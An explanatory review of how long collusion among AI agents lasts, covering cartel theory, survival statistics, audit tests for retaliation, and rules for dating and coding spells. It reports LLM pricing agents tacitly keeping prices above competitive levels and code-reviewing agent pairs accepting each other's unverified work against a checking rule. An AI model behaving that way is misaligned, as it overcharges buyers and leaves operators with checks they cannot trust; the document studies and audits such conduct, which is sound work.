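# How long collusion among deployed AI agents lasts, and what ends it

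## What holds a collusive arrangement together and what can end it

Collusion is joint conduct that benefits the parties to it at the expense of others. The textbook case is the price cartel, in which firms that should compete keep their prices high together and their customers pay more. In the last few years, researchers have found that AI agents, programs that choose actions on behalf of an operator, can do the same in simulated markets without being told to. Studying how long such an arrangement lasts requires some theory about why parties stay in it and some statistical vocabulary for describing lifetimes.

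Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two sellers each left pricing to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price, simulated customers bought, and each agent then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each agent was instructed to seek the highest long-run profit. The instructions mentioned neither cooperation nor retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices still settled above the competitive level, where each seller does the best it can for itself in a single round (the one-shot Nash equilibrium, in game theory). The original runs used GPT-4, and the result held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

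*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar market in which the competitive price was about $1.47 and a monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged about $1.92. Over ten runs, pairs of LLM agents instructed to value future profit settled at an average price of $1.80.

Agents can collude over more than prices. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of LLM agents that check each other's programming work. A rule allows an agent to accept the other's work only if it has the complete log of that work. The logs are thousands of characters long, but the agents can send each other only 200 characters per message, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. However, the reward usually favours acceptance. Pairs come to accept each other's work based on a summary, which leaves the operator with a check that verifies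 little.

A deployed agent is one that an operator has put to work in a real market or on a real task, and such agents differ in how much freedom they have. Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude authority over prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines, which has announced that generative AI determines a portion of its domestic fares. Fish and colleagues add Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors' designs in which a merchant agent only proposes a price change and an operator approves it. Two such agents can keep prices high only to the extent that the people reviewing their proposals approve them.

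Public field data on LLM pricing agents barely exist. Keppo and colleagues consider the deployments too recent to have produced such data at scale. In *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could point to only "a few real-world, empirical studies" of algorithmic collusion of any kind, and the LLM evidence it cited came from market simulations. Writing about AI agents in general, the CMA has said that most implementations are still fairly bounded and cautious. Evidence on colluding AI agents therefore comes almost entirely from simulations, and the best records of how long collusion lasts come from cartels that people ran.

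### The choice between staying and defecting

In any single round, each member of a collusive arrangement can earn more by defecting. A member that cuts its price while the other seller keeps its price high takes much of the other's business. If D is the profit from defecting once, C the profit per round from continuing to collude, and N the profit per round at the competitive level, then D > C > N.

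Repetition changes the calculation because the other member can respond to a defection in later rounds. The simplest response in the theory is the grim trigger, in which a member keeps the price high as long as everyone has done so and charges the competitive price for ever after any defection. How strongly this threat deters defection depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A member with δ near 1 is patient, and one with δ = 0 cares only about the present round.

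Staying yields C in every round, which is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, or C/(1 − δ). Defecting yields D now and N in every later round, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). A member therefore stays if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Suppose D = 15, C = 10 and N = 6. The threshold is (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56. A member that defects gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later round. At δ = 5/9, staying and defecting are both worth 22.5. A member with δ = 0.7 does better by staying (33.3 against 29), while one with δ = 0.4 does better by defecting (19 against 16.7).

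Keppo and colleagues prove this condition for two sellers that choose between a collusive price and the competitive one. Both sellers must meet it, so whether collusion holds depends on the less patient one. Keppo and colleagues also show that the threshold rises with the target price, because undercutting a higher price gains a seller more. The outcomes of their simulations match the condition at the extremes. Two agents with δ = 0.95 in their instructions reached the $1.80 above, and two with δ = 0 ended at the competitive $1.47. Nobody has shown that an LLM works through anything like this inequality, and Keppo and colleagues don't claim that one does.

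The grim trigger is also harsher than what LLM sellers seem to do. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tends to answer a rival's price cut with a cut of its own, which then fades over several rounds. A milder response deters less. If the other member in the worked example went back to the high price after two rounds, a defector would lose 4 twice instead of for ever, and the threshold would rise from 0.56 to about 0.72. After a single round of retaliation no δ below 1 would be high enough. (The threshold rises, too, when a defection may go unnoticed.)

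### Why the condition gives no lifetime

The inequality does not depend on how old the arrangement is. If D, C, N and δ stay fixed, a member that finds it worth staying in round 1 also finds it worth staying in round 1,000. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a study of 81 convicted international cartels, notes that on a simple reading of the theory, collusion never forms where the condition fails and may last forever where it holds. Most real cartels, however, form and later break up.

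Bichler and colleagues point out that repeated-game theory identifies which outcomes members could sustain, but not which of them will occur. They put LLM sellers into a market for identical goods, where the seller with the lower price gets every customer. Agents that set a price each round after reading the raw history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high against agents of the same design. Agents that worked from summaries and only periodically issued a plan for randomising their prices drifted down towards the competitive level. The single-round payoffs were the same in both cases, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference.

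For the arrangement to end, something has to change or go wrong, such as a shock that the members did not foresee. Levenstein and Suslow cite Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang for a model in which the condition holds when the cartel forms and a later shock breaks it. In the worked example, suppose a large customer appears who will give its whole order to the cheaper seller, so that D rises from 15 to 20. The threshold then rises from 0.56 to 10/14, or 0.71, and the member with δ = 0.7, which previously did better by staying, now gains by leaving. A shock can also make a member less patient. A firm close to bankruptcy, for example, puts little weight on future profits because it may not survive to collect them.

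Poor information can disrupt collusion even when the payoffs stay the same. A seller that sees only its own sales cannot tell a slump in demand from a secret price cut by its partner. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's model, which Levenstein and Suslow also draw on, members respond to bad sales by pricing competitively for a while, even though nobody has cheated. To an outsider this looks just like a breakup, and the difference hardly matters if the low prices last long enough.

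The remaining thing that can end collusion is outside action, such as a prosecutor using a search warrant or an operator reading the logs and changing the set-up. The basic inequality has no term for either.

### Three endings

Collusion can end through enforcement, defection or the arrival of entrants. Human cartels supply a clear case of each, all from Levenstein and Suslow.

- **Enforcement** is action from outside, by an operator, platform or authority, to stop or penalise the arrangement. The cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, broke up in 1995 after an informant, Mark Whitacre, cooperated with an FBI investigation of the producer Archer Daniels Midland. Convictions of firms and executives followed.
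- **Defection** is a member's departure from the joint conduct for its own gain. The aluminium phosphide cartel lasted only eleven months, after one producer charged well below the target price.
- **Entrants** are agents that join the market or task after the arrangement has formed and are not yet members. Chinese producers held 3 per cent of the world market for vitamin B6 in 1991 and 48 per cent in 1993. By the first half of 1994 the members had concluded that their agreement was no longer viable, and they ended it.

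An entrant can weaken the arrangement even by joining it. Each member's share of the profit (C) falls because there is one more party to share with, while the gain from undercutting everyone (D) stays about as large as before, so staying becomes less attractive.

Members of a collusive arrangement may punish a member that breaks it, as with the retaliatory price cuts that Fish and colleagues observed. The threat of punishment helps hold the arrangement together, and high prices may return after a price war. Enforcement, by contrast, comes from someone who wants to end the arrangement. Cahyono's experiment includes an operator's remedy that involved no fine or threat. Once pairs of agents had begun accepting unverified work, he lifted the limit on message length so that the complete logs could go through, and he planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding agents then accepted the faulty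 work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases with the three models he tested, practically the same as agents with no history of collusion. Outside action can also change what a member gains from defecting, as an offer of amnesty does, in which case both the outside action and the defection help end the arrangement.

### Spells, survival and hazard

A spell is one unbroken period of collusion with a dated start and end. In a hypothetical example, a platform follows ten pairs of pricing agents, each for twelve weeks from the start of its collusion, and seven spells end in that time.

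| Week | Running at the start of the week | Endings in the week | Hazard | Share of the ten still running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 (defection) | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 (enforcement, defection) | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 (entrant) | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 (enforcement) | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 (defection) | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 (entrant) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.3 |

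The last column, plotted against time, is the survival curve, which shows the share of spells that last beyond a given age. It starts at 1 and can only go down. The hazard is the rate at which ongoing spells end, and it can rise or fall with age. Weeks 2 and 10 had one ending each, but ten pairs could have stopped colluding in week 2 and only four in week 10, so the hazard was two and a half times as high in week 10. It was zero in weeks without an ending. A falling hazard may mean that arrangements become more stable with age, or only that the fragile ones ended first.

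Three pairs were still colluding when the twelve weeks were up. The platform knows that their spells lasted at least twelve weeks and knows nothing about when they ended. Statisticians call such a spell censored. Leaving these pairs out would be a mistake, because they are the longest-lived of the ten. The seven finished spells average 5.3 weeks. Counting the other three at twelve weeks each brings the average to 7.3, and that is still too low, since none of the three had actually ended. (Levenstein and Suslow also use the word in another way. When they study one cause of ending, they treat a cartel that ended from the other cause as censored, even though its end date is known.)

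Censoring seriously limits what the AI evidence can show about how long collusion lasts. Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, and all ten pairs of patient agents reached that point. In the run they describe in detail, the collusive phase began after round 76 and the run met the stopping rule by round 176. The design suits their question, which is whether collusion forms and how high the price goes. But it leaves ten collusive spells with no observed end, because each run stopped when the arrangement looked secure.

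### What differs when the members are software

A firm in a human cartel usually remains the same firm, with a memory of who cheated and a reputation to lose, but an AI agent may not persist in this way. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bars "Model A", the developer can return with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1 per cent and whose record is clean. Penalties are weaker when the developer can replace the penalised agent so easily. The same must be true of punishment by other members of the cartel, which works only if the defector is still there to be punished.

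An LLM agent's memory can also be edited, unlike a sales manager's. In the set-up that Fish and colleagues used, the LLM retained nothing between rounds and relied on the price history in its instructions and on notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers could rewind a run to an earlier round, replace an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erase its other notes and let the run continue. This led to substantially higher prices than when the plans were not replaced. Patience is just as easy to edit. Keppo and colleagues set δ through the instructions, so an operator could in principle move an agent across the threshold by rewriting a line.

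Replacing a member gives mixed results. Cahyono notes that pricing agents trained by Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has fitted its behaviour to its old partner. His LLM agents kept colluding with new partners. When he wiped one agent's memory and let the reward continue, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in at least half of the runs with each model. When he stopped the reward but left both memories intact, pairs that were not told of the change went on accepting each other's work in 78 to 100 per cent of episodes. Wiping both memories when the reward stopped reduced this to zero in every case.

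Operators also reset and update agents for reasons unrelated to collusion. A routine upgrade might end an arrangement that the operator never knew about, without any enforcement, defection or new entrant.

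## Telling collusion from high prices that nobody defends

Two sellers that both charge $1.80 in a market where competition would give $1.47 may be colluding. Or each may be following a habit that happens to produce a high price, and would keep to it whatever the other charged. The prices look the same in both cases, but the high prices end for different reasons, so anyone measuring how long collusion lasts has to tell the two apart first.

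*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. The paper also quotes the opposing view of Ibrahim Abada and colleagues, that the harm to consumers comes from the high price and not from the rule behind it. That view seems right for judging whether buyers overpaid, but it doesn't help predict how long they will keep overpaying.

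A high price is defended if undercutting it would provoke a response that makes undercutting unprofitable, and undefended otherwise. By the inequality in the previous section, an undefended price should not survive among agents that weigh up defection, since a defector would gain now and lose nothing later. When such a price does survive, it is because no agent tries a lower one or because none learns from trying. It can end when an agent tries a lower price and learns from the result, or when the operator changes the model or rewords the instructions.

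High prices that nobody defends can also last. In the model in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), sellers using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier, can stay at high prices forever without any punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that even Q-learners without memory can reach high prices, although they cannot respond to a rival's price cut because they cannot remember it. Economists call such cases spurious collusion.

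Pooling defended and undefended pairs distorts the estimates. Suppose a platform follows 100 undefended pairs, which end at a rate of 30 per cent a week, and 100 defended pairs, which end at 5 per cent a week. The combined rate is 17.5 per cent in the first week. By the ninth week, about 6 undefended and 66 defended pairs remain, and the combined rate has fallen to about 7 per cent, even though the rate for each kind hasn't changed.

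### How the audit works

Most studies of AI pricing report an outcome index, which places the average price p between the competitive price and the monopoly price:

index = (p − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs, at $1.80, score about 0.73. An index like this cannot show what would happen if one seller cut its price. It can also miss collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers agents that share an origin, such as the same base model, and coordinate without changing how often each makes any given bid. For example, two buyers in a series of auctions could each bid low as often as they would under competition, but in the same auctions as each other. A test that examines each agent's bids separately would not detect this coordination.

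Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test the response directly. (What they call enforcement is punishment by a rival, not action from outside.) Their central test has three steps:

1. Copy a running market in full, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random draws still to come.
2. In the copy, replace one agent's price for a single period, either with a price 10 per cent lower or with whatever price would earn it the most in that period.
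3. Let both versions run on for several periods and compare the other agent's prices.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 in the original, and one of them cuts its price to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

The two versions share random draws because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. With the same sampling seeds, the numbers that fix those draws, the two versions should give identical answers until the cut changes what the agents see. Tran and Yu checked this by comparing copies without any cut. For models run on their own machines, 94 to 98 per cent of the answers agreed. For models run remotely through OpenAI's API, only 23 to 45 per cent did. This makes those results noisier but does not bias them in either direction.

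When a rival cuts its price, even a seller that cares only about today's profit does best to lower its own price somewhat, so a response above zero is not enough to show punishment. At 1.81, such a seller would lower its price by about 0.43 per unit of the rival's cut, to roughly 1.73. Tran and Yu therefore test whether the response is larger than this baseline and whether the cut lowers the defector's total profit over that period and the next four to eight.

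Placebos and positive controls help guard against misreading the result. Placebos are agents with no reason to collude, such as a seller told to maximise only current-period profit. Positive controls are agents known to punish price cuts, which the audit should catch. As a positive control, Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight LLM, to hold the monopoly price and to answer a cut with one period at the competitive price. It lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of a rival's cut, and the cut lost money.

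The last check, the scale sweep, multiplies every price and cost by the same factor, which is equivalent to changing the unit of measurement. Any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, keeps the same index after this change, but an agent that sets prices by a fixed habit may not. One LLM had learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73, but the LLM still added 0.50, and its index fell from 0.06 to −0.94.

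### Who punishes

Q-learners do defend high prices, at least in the pricing game. They responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first cut lost money. This is in line with the original 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues.

Tran and Yu then trained small LLMs, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned more profit more likely. In separate set-ups, the LLM trained against copies of itself (self-play), against a tit-for-tat rival that always posted the LLM's previous price, and against a cheater. The cheater undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods, unless a costly price war deterred it. After training, Tran and Yu paired each LLM with a copy of itself and ran the audit. The table gives the first training run of each kind. Unit cost is 1, and profits and gains are in units of one period's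 competitive profit.

| Rival in training | Usual price | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The self-play agent ignored its rival and had no high price to defend. Its price cut lost money only because a cut from near the competitive price loses money anyway. In a simulated asset market, self-play led copies of Qwen3-0.6B to order exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. This earned them 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. They ordered the same amount when trading alone. In a market with half the background trading, the same habit earned 0.30 times the competitive profit.

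Against tit-for-tat, the LLM learned to keep its price high because its rival matched its cuts. That rival never cut first, so the LLM never practised responding to a cut. Tran and Yu call this result "deterred", and all three training runs ended this way. Against the cheater, the LLM learned to copy its rival's last price, in effect playing tit-for-tat itself. This defended a high price in four of nine runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three others, copies of the LLM held a high price, but a 10 per cent cut was profitable. In the last two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the 95 per cent interval for the share in which cuts are successfully punished is 14 to 79 per cent.

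No LLM learned to respond to the cheater with a price war, although this would have stopped the cheating and been profitable. Across the nine runs, the LLMs tried it only 5 to 23 times per run in some 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely for training to reinforce it.

LLMs that set prices from instructions alone, as most of those in the previous section do, rarely punished rivals for cutting prices. Of nine that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 did. Some of the others still charged high prices. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.85 on the price index, but −0.09 when all prices and costs were multiplied by ten. A high price like that could end just because the operator starts quoting in another currency.

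These results weaken one piece of earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues inferred retaliation partly from how a seller's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu ran the same regression on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after instructing it to care only about the current period. The coefficient was 0.21, about twice the value for GPT-4, so this pattern can appear without concern for the future. Tran and Yu did not audit GPT-4, so whether it defended its high prices remains open.

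### Equal profits, different stability

The tit-for-tat-trained pair and the cheater-trained pair charge the same price and earn almost the same profit. If one agent in the first pair cuts its price, its partner stays at 2.00 and the agent that made the cut keeps the gain. Tran and Yu forced only single-period cuts, but the partner did not react in the following periods, so a longer cut would presumably be profitable for as long as it lasted.

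In the second pair the partner copies the cut one period later. By then the defector has copied the partner's old price and is back at 2.00, so it is now the dearer seller, and the two can go on swapping the low price between them. Undercutting earns 0.395 of a period's competitive profit and being undercut costs 0.434, so with a discount factor δ the whole exchange is worth

0.395 − 0.434δ + 0.395δ² − 0.434δ³ + … = (0.395 − 0.434δ) / (1 − δ²).

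This is negative only if δ is above 0.395/0.434, or 0.91. The defence is weak, and it does not deter small cuts. Both sellers charge slightly more than the monopoly price of 1.925, so a cut of 2 per cent, even when matched, brings them closer to the most profitable price. A cut of 20 per cent clearly lowers the profit of the seller that makes it.

Copying price cuts also makes a pair of agents vulnerable to accidental ones. In one of the nine cheater-trained runs, one agent occasionally dropped its price to cost for no reason. The other copied it, and in 22 of 40 sessions both then stayed at cost for most of the second half. A partner that ignores cuts would not have followed. Defending a price therefore makes it less vulnerable to an agent that looks for a profitable cut, but more vulnerable to one that cuts by mistake. Whether a defended price outlasts an undefended one depends on which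 kind of agent is more common in the market, and the audit does not measure that.

The pricing experiments did not test either kind of agent against an entrant, because every market had two sellers. The closest evidence comes from markets that paired one agent of each kind. When the tit-for-tat-trained agent cut its price by 10 per cent, the cheater-trained agent matched the full cut for about five periods, and the cut lost money. When the cheater-trained agent made the cut, the tit-for-tat-trained agent did not respond, and the cut gained 0.40. If the same habits carried over to a third seller, two tit-for-tat-trained agents would keep their prices at 2.00 while an entrant took their customers, and two cheater-trained agents would follow the entrant's price down. Under a rule that dates the end of collusion from members' prices alone (see the next section), only the second case would count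 as an ending.

### GPT-5.2

Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' instructions in eight sessions of 100 periods. Two sessions settled at cartel-like prices, with index values of 0.75 and 0.88 and profits about one and a half times the competitive level. One settled so far above the monopoly price that both sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Of the other five, two settled at low prices, one had a large gap between the sellers' prices, and two ended with prices still falling. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues ran their sessions for 300 periods, so some of Tran and Yu's sessions might have become collusive if they had run longer.

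Sellers' responses to a price cut were much more consistent than their prices. Across all eight sessions, when a rival cut its price by 10 per cent, a seller lowered its own by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, against 0.37 for a seller that only maximises current profit. GPT-5.2 seems to respond to cuts in a way that would reliably defend a high price, but it only sometimes charges one.

Tran and Yu then rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions from their final state and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched every cut in full. In the session at 1.81, both sellers returned to their old price in the next period after five of the six cuts, so a spell there can survive a defection with little visible change in prices. They also reran that session with one sentence of the instructions changed to tell the agents to care only about the current period. The rival then cut its price by 0.40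 for each unit of the forced cut, no more than the baseline, even though its notes still contained the plan to match cuts. That comparison rests on four cuts in one session, and Tran and Yu chose the two sessions after the fact because their prices were high.

### What the audit can miss

The trained LLMs had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 100,000 periods of play, compared with millions for the Q-learners. The sessions lasted 60 to 200 periods. Larger models or longer training might produce punishment that did not appear in these runs. The API noise matters most for GPT-5.2, but noise is an unlikely explanation for why it matches 10 per cent cuts. Even on the most cautious reading of the data, its response is at least 0.77 per unit of the cut.

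Forcing a price cut for one period also cannot reveal a strategy that punishes only lasting cuts. Poor information makes punishment hard to detect too. In the asset market, traders instructed to punish showed no clear response when they could see only the total of all orders, because random trading kept triggering their punishment whether or not anyone had defected.

A more basic objection concerns the Q-learners, one of the positive controls. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs and then switched learning off. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as expected. But in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, and in 914 the two prices would return to the same pattern from any starting point. They also computed the best series of prices against each fixed partner,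 which raised the defector's profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

Tran and Yu also found that Q-learners cut after a rise. They count any rule that makes undercutting unprofitable as punishment, whatever its origin, so the two papers disagree partly over definitions. But the 17.5 per cent figure also means that a price can pass the one-period test and still be vulnerable to a defector that plans several periods ahead, which is probably more useful for judging whether the price will survive. A verdict of "punishes" is best read as meaning that the particular cuts tested were unprofitable.

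All of this requires a market that someone can copy. For a deployed agent, Tran and Yu suggest replicating its market or comparing forced cuts across similar markets, with less precise results. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses data and requires no forced cuts. It checks whether a seller's behaviour could be competitive under some plausible costs and demand. This audit is easier to apply in the field, but it does not show whether a rival would respond to a defection.

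### Whether written reasoning can replace the test

LLM agents write notes and often reason in text before they act, but this text does not reliably show whether they will retaliate, so the experiment is still needed. In Tran and Yu's pricing runs, the open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but none of them retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate. In the asset market, Qwen3-8B traders could message each other. Excluding periods when the asset was worth nothing, about 80 per cent of the messages proposed acting together ("Let's coordinate on buying"), but none contained a threat, and no trader responded to a forced deviation.

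In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the stated reasoning of nine LLMs with their pricing. They extracted the causes each agent gave for its prices, such as the rival's last price, and used the price record to estimate which variables actually predicted its next move. They also compared each agent's stated intentions with its pricing. The model with the most collusive outcomes reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed what its prices depended on. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which rivals it was reacting to in markets with three sellers, but it also kept its prices above the competitive level, so accurate reasoning was not a sign of competitive pricing. Because Lee and Park measure collusion by profits, their result does not show which of these models would punish a defector.

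An agent's written plans can affect its behaviour. Fish and colleagues changed later prices by replacing those plans, as the previous section described. But GPT-5.2 stopped following its own plan to match price cuts when one sentence of its instructions changed, so a written threat is weak evidence that an agent would punish a rival.

The better use of an agent's written plan may be to choose what to test. In the session where prices settled at about 2.56, above the monopoly price, one GPT-5.2 plan was to match the rival exactly if the rival's price fell below 2.55. An auditor who had read that plan would know to force the rival's price well below 2.55 and see whether the agent matched it.

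## Recording when an arrangement began, when it ended and why

Measuring how long collusion lasts requires judgement about when each arrangement began, when it ended and why it ended. Levenstein and Suslow had detailed accounts of prosecuted cartels, but they still warn that they are dating "the formal breakup of an informal institution". A simulation can record every price and message, but its author still has to decide what counts as a beginning or an end. The rules below draw partly on human cartels and partly on simulated AI agents.

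### When it began

Levenstein and Suslow date a cartel's start from the first known agreement between any two members. Firms join at different times, and some cartels begin in one region and spread to others, so counting only from when every member had joined would leave out the early years. The recorded dates still tend to be late, because authorities often suspect an earlier start that they cannot prove.

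AI agents may collude without making an agreement that can be dated. Cahyono distinguishes pairs that agreed in their messages to waive the checking rule from pairs in which one agent privately relaxed it. Pairs running GPT-6-Luna, one of his three models, colluded without ever making an explicit agreement, so a rule that dates collusion from the first agreement would give them no start date.

The alternative is to date collusion from what the agents do. Using the first joint act, such as the first round in which both sellers charge a high price, misses no cases but also counts coincidences, since two sellers that are still trying out prices may both charge 1.80 once. Requiring a second joint act, as Cahyono does, excludes some of these coincidences.

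Requiring a run of stable prices is stricter still. Keppo and colleagues stopped their simulations after 100 rounds of stable prices. Chance will hardly ever produce a run that long, but a rule requiring one would also miss a genuine spell of collusion that lasted 60 rounds. Stable prices can also be competitive, as when Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents met the same condition at $1.47. Collusive prices need not be equal or constant. When Calvano et al. trained pairs of Q-learners, both sellers settled on the same fixed price in little more than a quarter of the sessions. In the rest, the two prices differed, moved in cycles, or both.

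For pricing agents, a reasonable compromise is to require that the average price stay well above the competitive level for a short run, perhaps ten rounds, whether or not the sellers' prices match. Where agents check each other's work and every joint act already breaks a rule, two such acts may be enough.

If a run must reach a minimum length to count as an arrangement, the log should contain both the round in which it began and the round in which it reached that length. Suppose the minimum is ten rounds and a run begins in round 1. Dating the arrangement from round 1 gives the right length. But a run that broke off in round 6 would never have entered the data, so counting the rounds before round 10 as time at risk of ending would make young arrangements look less likely to end than they are. The arrangement should join the group at risk only from round 10, at an age of ten rounds.

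### When it ended, and why a price war may not be the end

The simplest rule is to end the spell when any member first departs from the joint conduct. This requires no judgement, but it records an end even when the members soon resume colluding. Levenstein and Suslow instead date the end to when the members give up trying to collude. They do not count minor defections, which members tolerated or punished lightly, and they reason that as long as firms are negotiating, some of them must expect collusion to be profitable.

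That rule can be hard to apply. A cartel may go on meeting with little effect on prices, and Levenstein and Suslow lacked the information to separate such cartels from effective ones. Members may also disagree about whether their cartel ended, as those of the organic peroxides cartel later did. With AI agents, a researcher would have to infer from their messages and notes that they had given up, and the previous section showed that these are a poor guide to what agents will do.

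A third option is to end the spell only when a lapse lasts longer than a fixed tolerance. *Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information* (Green and Porter, 1982) provides the best argument for a tolerance. In its model, described earlier, price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. The wars make cheating unprofitable, but members have to fight one after every bad slump, because otherwise each could cheat in secret and let the others blame weak demand. After each war, they go back to colluding.

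Suppose a slump bad enough to set off a price war comes in 5 per cent of collusive rounds, and each war lasts four rounds. The arrangement could go on indefinitely, but a first-lapse rule would split it into spells averaging about 20 rounds. A coder who saw only the prices would probably attribute each ending to defection, and the mistake would become clear only when the high prices returned.

The tolerance should therefore be at least as long as the agents' usual punishments. Most punishments by Calvano et al.'s Q-learners ended after five to seven periods, so a five-round tolerance would split some continuing arrangements in two. In one session that Calvano et al. mapped completely, the agents returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point, in 6 steps on average and 18 at most. The GPT-5.2 sellers described in the previous section usually returned after a single period,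 so for them even five rounds would be longer than necessary. However, a long tolerance can hide a real breakup followed by a fresh start.

### An invented 60-round log

Two sellers charge 1.80 in rounds 1 to 24. In round 25 one of them cuts its price, the other does the same, and prices stay low until both return to 1.80 in round 28. They hold that price through round 50. In round 51 a third seller enters at 1.50, and prices fall to the competitive level for the rest of the log. For simplicity, this example counts an arrangement as starting at the first joint act.

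| Tolerance | Spells | Ended by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rounds 1–24 (24 rounds) and 28–50 (23 rounds) | Defection, then entry |
| 5 rounds | Rounds 1–50 (50 rounds) | Entry |
| 10 rounds | Rounds 1–50 (at least 50 rounds) | Censored |

The last row is as it is because the log stops after exactly ten rounds of low prices, so a return to high prices in round 61 would still fall within the tolerance. With a five-round tolerance, the researcher can declare the spell over in round 56, the sixth low round, and should then date its end to round 50.

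The choice of tolerance mostly affects the estimate for defection. With no tolerance, the log has 47 rounds at risk and one ending from each cause, or about 2.1 defections and 2.1 entries per 100 rounds. With a five-round tolerance, it has 50 rounds at risk, 2 entries per 100 rounds and no defections. Members can resume colluding after a price cut, whereas an entrant is more likely to stay, so a longer tolerance will usually make defection look rarer relative to entry. A study should report its results under at least two tolerances and still record the price cut in round 25 as an event within the spell.

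The 50-round spell also includes three rounds of low prices. All 50 rounds count towards how long the arrangement survived, but an estimate of what buyers overpaid should use only the other 47.

The end rule should use profits as well as prices. Suppose the two sellers had kept their prices at 1.80 after the entrant arrived, and had lost most of their customers as a result. Under a rule based only on prices, they would still count as colluding in round 60. But if their profits had fallen to the competitive level or below, the arrangement would no longer benefit them, so it would not be collusion as defined here.

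### Coding the cause

Each spell gets one of five codes.

| Code | When it applies | What it may be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | An operator, platform or authority acts to stop or penalise the arrangement | A change that the operator made for other reasons |
| Defection | A member departs for its own gain, and joint conduct does not resume within the tolerance | An accidental price cut, or a refusal by an agent that has lost its memory |
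| Entry | An agent from outside the arrangement joins the market or task, and joint conduct breaks down in response | An entrant that arrives after the breakdown has begun |
| Technical ending | A model update, memory loss or shutdown ends the arrangement without anyone intending it to | Enforcement by the same means |
| Censored | The record stops while the spell is running, or during a lapse still within the tolerance | A known ending with an unknown cause |

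Wiping an agent's memory can be enforcement or a technical ending, depending on why the operator did it. If an agent drops its price because of a malfunction, the closest code is "technical ending" rather than defection, because the agent was not acting for its own gain. If only the date of an ending is known, the cause should stay blank. Levenstein and Suslow could assign a cause to 79 of their 81 cartels.

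Many endings have more than one cause. The vitamin B2 cartel suffered from both cheating and growing Chinese exports, and Levenstein and Suslow recorded entry as the cause because they judged it more important. The European Commission acted against the pre-insulated pipe cartel after a complaint from a competitor that the cartel had tried to eliminate. Leniency cases can also have mixed causes, as when a member confesses because the cartel is no longer profitable.

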